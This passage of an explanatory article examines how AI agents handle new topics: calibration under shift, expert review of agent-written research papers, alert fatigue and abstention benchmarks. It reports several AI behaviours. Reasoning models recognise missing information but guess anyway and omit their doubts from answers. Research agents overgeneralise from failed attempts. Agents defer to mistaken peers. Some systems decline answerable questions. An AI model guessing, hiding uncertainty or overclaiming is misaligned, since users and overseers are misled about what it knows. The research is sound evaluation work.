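The threshold is then the first score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new question, whose score is unknown and is treated as infinite.

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration questions are about new topics, but half of users' current questions are. Each new-topic calibration question gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each familiar one gets 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The 10 new-topic questions then count as much as the other 90 combined.

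In the aircraft noise data, reweighting raised the share of ranges that contained the true value from 82.2% to 90.8%. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. When they instead estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart, the share was 91.0%. The classifier didn't need correct answers for the new data, so an agent system could estimate weights from today's questions before anyone has checked the answers.

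Relying heavily on a few examples makes the result less stable. A common estimate of how many equally weighted examples the sample is worth is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

which gives 36 for the 100 questions above. If only one of them concerned a new topic, its weight would be 50 and the total for all 100 would be 100. Another question about a new topic would add 50 more at infinity, a third of the total. Since that is above 10%, no finite threshold would exist. Reweighting therefore runs into the same shortage of examples as separate calibration.

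It also requires that a question have the same answers in the old and the new data, but new events often change the answers. The correct answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" changed in July 2026 but the wording did not, so weights based on the wording can't correct for the change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weights must also be known or closely approximated, and proposes methods for data that aren't exchangeable.

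Multi-agent systems can break exchangeability even on familiar topics. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model calibrated while answering alone and then deployed where it can read other agents' answers. If the others agree on a mistake, the model may follow them with high confidence. The questions are the same in both settings, so reweighting them can't correct the threshold. Developers would need to calibrate the agents together, under deployment conditions.

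### A stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule that this approach suggests, which is to raise the threshold only for inputs that a detector marks as unfamiliar. Small language models chose from lists of options, such as 77 categories for messages from bank customers. The detector compared the model's internal representation of each input with those of familiar inputs and marked the most distant ones as unfamiliar.

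The researchers set one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two practice datasets that stood in for unfamiliar ones. They applied the stricter threshold to unknown inputs. They aimed to keep errors at or below 10% in 27 tests, combining nine kinds of unfamiliar data with three training runs. Coverage in the table is for the unfamiliar data only.

| Threshold rule | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Tests above 10% errors | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Tests above 10% errors |
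|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from familiar tasks | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.4% | 6 of 27 |
| Stricter threshold for unknown inputs | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| Stricter threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

Using the detector made almost no difference, partly because the threshold from the practice data was not always stricter, so marking an input as unknown often changed nothing. Distance also predicted errors poorly. Some distant inputs were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some knowledge questions that looked familiar. Used alone, distance separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance for the larger model and barely better for the smaller one. Kamath and colleagues' detector had failed in a similar way.

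A stricter threshold for all inputs worked better, but it also cut Qwen3-4B's coverage of familiar inputs from 92.9% to 85.3%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule only when they analysed their results, so they say it needs confirmation. They also state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

Their results support the calibrator more clearly. With thresholds chosen by the same procedure, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests when its own probability was used, and in 5 when a learned score was used. For the larger model, this happened in 5 tests with its own probability and 3 with the learned score. Ordinary conformal prediction, answering only when one option remained, gave average error rates of 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger. These rates show that a guarantee about sets of options is not enough to control errors in single answers.

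No threshold could have helped much on the hardest data. For bank messages and financial news, 30 to 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% with the highest confidence. Raising a threshold improves accuracy only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones.

These experiments don't rule out a higher threshold for new topics, because the detector measured only distance from a few familiar tasks. Errors may be easier to predict from whether an event happened after the model's training and how many independent sources covered it. Kamath, Salem, Saeed and their colleagues worked with fixed sets of questions, so their results don't show how a higher threshold would affect users of a deployed agent. A developer could find out by saving the drafts that the threshold withholds and checking them once the facts are settled. If 95% of the withheld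 drafts turned out to be right, the threshold would be too strict.

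## Sending an agent's output to experts

A system that withholds a draft can send it to an expert in the field. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report what experts found in an agent's work on questions with no published answers.

### Two unpublished research questions

The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the main question of a research paper that isn't public yet, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The paper's findings aren't in the agent's training data or on the web, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

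Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper examines whether developers can measure and control a language model's character traits by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when new data makes such a model less accurate, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

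Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model calls, computing credits for experiments, and access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Much of this work gives quick feedback, like the coding tasks described earlier. Choosing a worthwhile experiment doesn't, and the authors rejected both papers:

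| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, an author of the Personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait partly by counting such words. That could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was.

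Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, objected mainly to the agent's logic. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also offered a detector that didn't use these signals, but he found that it largely repeated published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

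Both agents had narrowed their search early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

### What a reader outside the field could have seen

Kirgis and colleagues didn't give the papers to human readers from other fields. The closest substitute is the AI reviewer that saw only the PDF, which raised many of the authors' objections:

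| Objection by the authors | Comment in the agent's final AI review |
|---|---|
| The agent hand-picked the traits | the traits are the "friendliest possible case" |
| Counting typical words may be circular | a fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
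| The detector repeats earlier work | the method is "off-the-shelf and weak" |

A careful outsider could therefore probably have found several of the faults. Some were obvious. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the Personas paper had no charts of its results in the main text.

The authors' knowledge mattered more for judging what the faults meant. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't help, so he could accept those negative results while rejecting the general conclusion. Africa recognised an unexpected finding in the Personas paper, that a model could pick up the style associated with harmful behaviour without behaving harmfully. An outsider might have dismissed that finding along with the paper's other results.

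The AI reviews also distinguished good papers from bad less well than the table suggests. They listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The PDF-only reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its verdict.

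In a fairer test, researchers from neighbouring fields would grade the agents' papers mixed with good and bad papers by people, without knowing who wrote which.

### How little two cases can establish

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on half of such questions, they would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and if they succeeded on 75%, they would do so about 6% of the time. The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw similar faults. This makes the choice of model or harness a less likely explanation for the faults, but the sample still covers only two questions.

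The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. They are also co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The reviews are public and their objections are specific, so other experts can check them.

The study also doesn't compare these results with results on questions that published research had already answered. The agents might have made the same mistakes on those questions, so novelty may not have caused the failures. Still, the study shows that an agent can finish a long technical project on a new question and produce a paper that experts consider unsound. The team plans to test more papers and newer models.

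### How many reports go to review

A simple rule is to send an expert every report that a novelty detector marks as new. Imagine 1,000 reports, 100 of them on new topics. The detector catches 80% of the new ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It sends

80 + 90 = 170

reports to review, of which 80, or 47%, are on new topics. The other 20 reports on new topics go out without review.

The share of new topics changes the result, even if the detector stays the same:

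| New topics per 1,000 reports | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Sent to review | Share truly new | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% | 20 |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 310 | 77% | 60 |

When new topics are rare, most reviews are false alarms. Hospitals have the same problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model that caught 62% of cases. Sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of hospital stays, so the model gave six false alerts for every true one.

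If each review takes two hours, 170 reviews take 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one expert. A more sensitive detector that caught 95 of the 100 new topics but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest would send 365 reports to experts. The developer would need 195 more reviews to catch 15 more reports on new topics.

A better trigger for expert review would depend on whether the novelty matters. Similarly, according to the background to the TabPFN question, detectors for changes in data are useless in critical settings if they also react to harmless changes. A report on a well-known event from last week may not need an expert if many independent sources agree. The system could reserve review for reports whose main conclusion depends on new material and has few independent sources, or whose confidence score falls below the answering threshold.

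Experts should also check a random sample of the reports that the detector didn't flag. In the main example, there are 830 unflagged reports, including the 20 that the detector missed. A sample of 83 would include only about two of those 20, so the developer would have to combine samples from several batches to estimate how many the detector misses.

### What the reviewer needs

Nguyen couldn't tell which detector had produced one of the agent's results, because the main text and the appendix described different methods. A reviewer who has to reconstruct what an agent did has less time to judge whether it was right. The agent should therefore list each claim that depends on new material, the sources behind it and the searches that found nothing. For a report on the phone battery, the list could look like this:

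| Item | Information for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The battery overheats while charging |
| Support | One buyer's post from Saturday, with a link |
| Copies | Six websites that repeat the post |
| Searches without success | Independent temperature tests, a recall notice, a statement from the maker |
| Question | Does the post describe a fault, or normal warming? |

A reviewer who can see the failed searches doesn't have to repeat them and can tell where the agent didn't look. A battery engineer might notice that the agent never searched for reports on an older phone with the same battery. Established facts, such as the phone's release date, can stay off the list.

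The best time to ask an expert may be before the agent writes its report. After the TabPFN agent rejected its six approaches, a short conversation with Nguyen might have been more useful than his detailed review at the end. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failed attempts into a sweeping negative claim. An agent that can stop and ask for help has less reason to make such a claim.

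### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

COVID-19's arrival in American hospitals shows what can happen to a warning system when conditions change suddenly. Many used a model from the software company Epic Systems that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many patients would trigger an alert at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day.

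| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left fewer healthy patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%.

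The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that the number of alerts felt untenable, according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital had a clinical AI committee that could act on their complaints.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that distribution shift caused the false alerts, because COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned from earlier patients. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, since the remaining patients were also sicker on average. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts how many alerts were false or what the hospital lost by switching them off.

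A surge of new topics could overload an agent's reviewers in the same way. In the earlier example, the queue grows from 170 to 310 reports when the share of new topics rises from 10% to 30%. If the developer cleared the queue by switching off the detector, those reports would go out unreviewed just when more of them concerned new topics. A developer should decide in advance which reports can wait and who may change the rule. Frontline users also need an easy way to report problems, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend for hospitals.

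Epic has since improved the model, but false alarms remain common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in four health systems. When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version was right about 13 to 26% of the hospital visits it flagged, compared with 7 to 14% for the old version. The alert threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital's threshold may not suit another.

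They also recommend silencing repeated alerts, perhaps for eight hours after the first. An agent system could similarly group reports about the same event. If 50 users ask about the phone battery, an expert can check the shared claims once.

### Fatigue, automation bias and the shortage of experts

Reviewers who see too many false alarms may start approving reports without reading them closely, a problem called alert fatigue. The nurses' complaints at Michigan are consistent with this, but the study of 24 hospitals did not measure fatigue.

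Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, even when there is evidence against it. Finlayson and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening, where radiologists who relied too much on a computer-aided system became worse at detecting disease. The example is one entry in a checklist, so it is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is for people reviewing an agent's reports. Feng and Liu cite experiments in which people working with AI didn't always do better than either did alone.

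Errors that reviewers miss add to those the detector misses. Suppose 40 of the 100 reports on new topics contain a serious error, and the detector flags 32 of these, the same share as it flags of all 100. If reviewers notice three quarters of the errors in the flagged reports, they correct 24 reports and the other 16 go out wrong. If fatigue or automation bias means they notice only half, 24 of the 40 go out wrong.

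A developer can measure this by adding a few reports with known errors to the queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. Reviewers could also read the sources and write down their own conclusion before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so it suits the few claims that matter most.

Finding a suitable reviewer is hardest when a topic has just emerged. Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already spent months on the questions, but they were limited to two papers because they needed experts with days to spare. For the phone battery, the maker's engineers know the most but have a stake in the answer. An independent battery researcher knows how batteries fail but may never have seen this phone. The developer may need to ask the researcher about the mechanism and leave open the question about this particular phone.

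Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. One expert's approval of a report on a new topic is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially if the expert had only an hour to read it.

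### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can cheaply check a person's work, such as the screening of papers for a systematic review, a study that collects all research meeting set criteria. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions with language models' decisions on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. People and models separately read each title and abstract and decided whether to keep the paper.

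The researchers examined 108 disagreements and attributed five to human error. In four of these, people had missed a relevant paper. In one case, two people overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, but both models picked it out. The fifth case was inconclusive.

Most of the other disagreements came from misreadings by the models, unclear criteria or vague abstracts. Some models kept papers about testing AI when the review was about using AI for testing. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't classify the company as part of the software industry.

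Checking 108 disagreements to find four missed papers is worthwhile when each check means rereading an abstract, but it would be much less so if each one took an expert two hours. The rule for combining models' votes also matters. In one review of 445 papers, a person kept 33. Three models agreed on keeping 43, but if a vote from either of two models had been enough, they would have kept 228.

Automation bias may have inflated the count of human errors. Mäntylä and colleagues recorded an error when people changed their decision after reading the model's reasons, but some of those people may have deferred to a persuasive explanation. Comparing decisions also can't reveal a paper that both the people and the models missed.

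A model is more useful for pointing out possible oversights in a report than for approving it. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluation found real faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An expert who received the same list of faults could pick out the one or two that undermined the conclusion and tell the agent to start again.

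## Saying what is not known

Some questions about a new topic remain unanswered even after a long search and an expert's review. The report should then state what is missing, but language models often give a definite answer instead.

### Six kinds of question without a direct answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. More than 35,000 of the questions have no proper direct answer, and the paper sorts these into six kinds. The examples about the leopards and the dog come from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

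| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will win the 2050 World Cup? | nobody knows |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | leopards have no wings |
| Stale | Who is the British prime minister? (after a change) | the training data is out of date |
| Subjective | Is it worse to lie to a friend or to a stranger? | people reasonably disagree |
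| Underspecified context | How much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | the dog's weight is missing |
| Underspecified intent | When does the school year start? | the user didn't name a country |

A question about the phone battery on its first Sunday would come under "answer unknown", because nobody has tested the battery yet.

To find questions whose correct answers had changed, the researchers compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 editions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. They expected the model to abstain on those questions. A model without a search tool can't tell which answers have changed since its training. If it declined every question about current affairs, it would also withhold many answers that are still correct.

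For some of the underspecified questions, the researchers took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

### How AbstentionBench scores a reply

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail, and correcting a false premise all count as abstaining. On stale questions, an approximate answer also counts if the model adds a disclaimer about its cutoff.

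A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. However, its instructions included the label showing whether the tested model should abstain. This may have influenced the judge and raised the recall figures, though it matters less for comparisons between models.

Recall varied greatly between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, even across versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On FreshQA, the models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore choose a model that is more likely to give outdated answers.

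### The effect of training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually covers. Each pair shares the same underlying model, so the extra training is the likely cause.

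Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of maths problems. The models often invented the missing detail, and many expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

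The researchers suspect that the training rewards are responsible. Developers often reward a reasoning model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct, which may teach the model to give a definite answer every time. The Tülu 3 models offer some support for this. Their developers released a copy after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards.

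A system prompt that described when to abstain improved both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit without retraining.

### Results from 2026

AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary versions, reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to answering, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing.

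The models usually identified what information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small models with a reward that penalised this extra reasoning. The training improved abstention performance by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain may be smaller on other subjects.

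People also answered some of the questions. The 83 who passed an attention check recognised unanswerable questions more accurately than any of the reasoning models. But the people had an easier task, because they saw examples first and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to decline in their own words.

An explicit option to decline can also help agents. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave three Claude models 18 research tasks, sometimes with the data withdrawn. When the questions included the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the agents' sensitivity to the withdrawal rose from 0.25 to 0.44. People asking for a report rarely offer this option, so a developer would have to put it in the agent's instructions.

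### Why models guess

In one test, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to how developers train and test models.

Initial training is part of the cause. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can learn the date only from text that mentions it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer instead, but most tests give developers little reason to teach it that.

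Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit.

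Suppose two systems correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The table shows their total scores when each wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 3 points.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Careful system (60 right, 40 declined) | Guessing system (64 right, 36 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
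| 3 | 60 | −44 |

With no penalty, the guessing system ranks first despite its 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives the cost as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

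| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | decline |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | answer |

The question should state the target and the penalty so that the model can account for them. The researchers also want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because separate tests for invented answers attract less attention. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. In it, Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

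Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail. For example, the BrowseComp experiment with the supporting documents removed gave no credit for declining to answer.

The mathematics shows that guessing raises expected scores under this scoring, but it doesn't show how much the benchmarks contribute to models' actual guessing. Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with the penalty and one without, would measure the effect directly.

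### Tests with a penalty

Two papers use scoring rules of this kind. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells the model how many points, λ, it will lose for a wrong answer, and repeats the test with different values of λ. *I-CALM* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 point but gives partial credit for "I don't know". The last column of the table follows from the scores.

| Test | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
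|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with λ = 3 | +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| The same, with λ = 9 | +1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| *I-CALM* | +1 | +0.4 | −1 | 70% |

In both tests, the model also reports its confidence, so researchers can check whether its decisions match that confidence. If a model reports 60% confidence but answers when a mistake loses 3 points, either the confidence figure or the decision is wrong. *I-CALM* also collects a best guess from models that decline to answer. If those guesses are usually right, the model is too cautious.

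An agent system could use the same idea for new topics by putting a higher confidence target in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could be the best at every target if the instructions state the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) aims to train such a model and reports that doing so has been difficult. It describes an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, which varied the target during training but did not teach the model a consistent strategy. One explanation was that the varying targets made training too noisy, and another was that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all.

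A model that is overconfident about new topics will answer questions about them too often, even if it follows its target perfectly. A separate threshold has the same problem.

### "No record" and "after my cutoff"

A refusal is more useful when it gives the correct reason. A user who reads "I have no record of this event" knows that the event may have happened anyway, and one who reads "this would be after my cutoff" knows to search for it. ChatGPT gave neither reason when it denied that Maduro had been captured.

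In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (September 2026), Zheng, Shao and colleagues separate these two reasons in a training prompt. Their main aim is to teach models about events after the models' training cutoff. To ensure that no model had seen the events in training, they invented 41 events for 2030 to 2035, including typhoons, elections and a football World Cup.

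The researchers trained three small models on invented news articles and on pairs of better and worse answers. For questions about the new facts, the better answer was the correct one, and the worse answer was outdated, invented or unnecessarily cautious. For questions about unknown events or overly specific details, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane, declining was better than inventing an answer.

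They then asked 258 questions that the models should decline, after adding 542 new facts. The table shows how often each model declined.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the events only | Trained on the events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

With the general examples, Gemma declined 21 more questions than before training. Llama declined six more, which could be chance, and Olmo declined 29 fewer. Training a model on new events can therefore make it worse at declining questions about events it hasn't learned, even when the training includes examples of declining.

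These scores combine all the reasons for declining, so they don't show whether the models gave the right one. A fairer test of the distinction would mix invented events from before the cutoff with real events from after it, and grade the stated reason separately. Some questions should leave out the date, because a model can easily recognise "in 2034" as after its cutoff.

Zheng and colleagues also found systems that declined to answer too often. Methods that looked up the new facts in a structured database declined 72.5% of answerable questions on average. They first describe this as excessive caution despite having the relevant facts, but later note that the methods often failed to find those facts. If a method hadn't found the facts, declining was reasonable and the problem was in the search.

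### Confidence in long reports

A single confidence score for a whole report can hide a weak claim. Suppose a report on the phone makes nine established claims, such as its price and release date, with 95% confidence each, and one claim about its battery with 20% confidence. The average is 87.5%, although the reader probably cares most about the battery.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to score a text's claims separately. A language model splits the text into claims of at most 15 words. A verifier, which may use retrieval or web search, scores each claim, and the system adjusts the scores using examples with known answers. The system can then search again for evidence on low-scoring claims or send them to a person.

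A report can be unreliable even when each of its claims is well calibrated. If 20 claims each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36% (0.95²⁰).

Checking calibration requires known correct answers, which usually don't exist for open-ended reports. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) considers the usual methods largely infeasible for this reason and proposes estimating confidence while the agent writes. *DualStake* (2026) asks a search agent for its confidence after each retrieval and again after it answers. The scores just before and after the answer rest on the same evidence, so if confidence rises between them, the agent has become more certain by writing the answer.

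Even recent models can be badly overconfident. *VIALS* (2026) asked models to interpret images from the life sciences and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave a 4 or 5 to more than 96% of their answers. No model was right on more than 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5. These were difficult questions about images, so the figures don't carry over directly to written reports.

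Earlier results suggest that calibration will also be worse on new topics. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, answers with the same confidence score were right much less often on unfamiliar questions. Those tests used an older model that gave short answers, while an agent writing a report can also make errors in search and synthesis.

A familiar theme can also make a model more likely to judge a new claim. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini responded that it had no reliable basis for judging 55 to 63% of the false claims about four recent events, including the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse. The share was only 17% for claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum long predate the model's training cutoff, so many of these claims probably resembled ones in its training data.

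Developers could measure the effect of novelty by saving the confidence score of every claim and checking the claims a few months later. They would then compare how often claims with the same score were correct on new and established topics.

### What a useful statement contains

Numbers alone don't tell a reader why a claim is uncertain. A useful statement gives the date of the search, the number of independent sources, what is in dispute and what would change the conclusion. For the phone battery, it could contain the following:

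| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the search | Sunday at 6 pm, two days after the phone went on sale |
| Independent sources | one buyer's post, which six websites repeat |
| In dispute | whether the phone has a fault or the buyer noticed normal warming |
| What would change the conclusion | an independent temperature test, or a recall by the maker |

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information", is true of every report. It therefore can't help a reader tell a weak report from a strong one. Suppose 10% of a system's reports have a wrong main conclusion, so the odds of an error are 1:9. If a specific warning appears on 60% of the wrong reports and 10% of the right ones, it multiplies those odds by 6:

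(1:9) × (60% / 10%) = 6:9

A report with the warning then has a 40% chance of containing an error. A disclaimer on every report multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the chance at 10%. Google's notice about changing results falls between the two, because it appears only on certain searches but doesn't identify the doubtful claim.

The difference also affects how to read AbstentionBench scores. On stale questions, a model could get full recall by giving an outdated answer with a standard sentence about its training cutoff. Precision would fall if it added that sentence to every answer, but neither score measures whether the user learned which fact to check.

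These calculations describe the information in a warning, not how people respond to it. Readers may skip a disclaimer they have seen many times, much as nurses can become used to false alarms. The detail in a specific statement, on the other hand, may make the whole report look more carefully researched than it is.

A developer could test both by giving readers reports whose claims have since proved true or false. One group would see no warning, another the general disclaimer and a third the specific statement. Readers would rate how likely each claim was to be true and decide whether to act on it, for example by charging the phone overnight. A good warning lowers belief in the false claims much more than in the true ones, while one that lowers both equally only makes readers more suspicious.

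The agent should probably also put the uncertainty in the same paragraph as the claim, because a reader who looks up only the battery may never reach a note at the end. It should include the search date there, so that someone who finds the report three months later can see that it describes the phone's first weekend and check whether anyone has tested the battery since.
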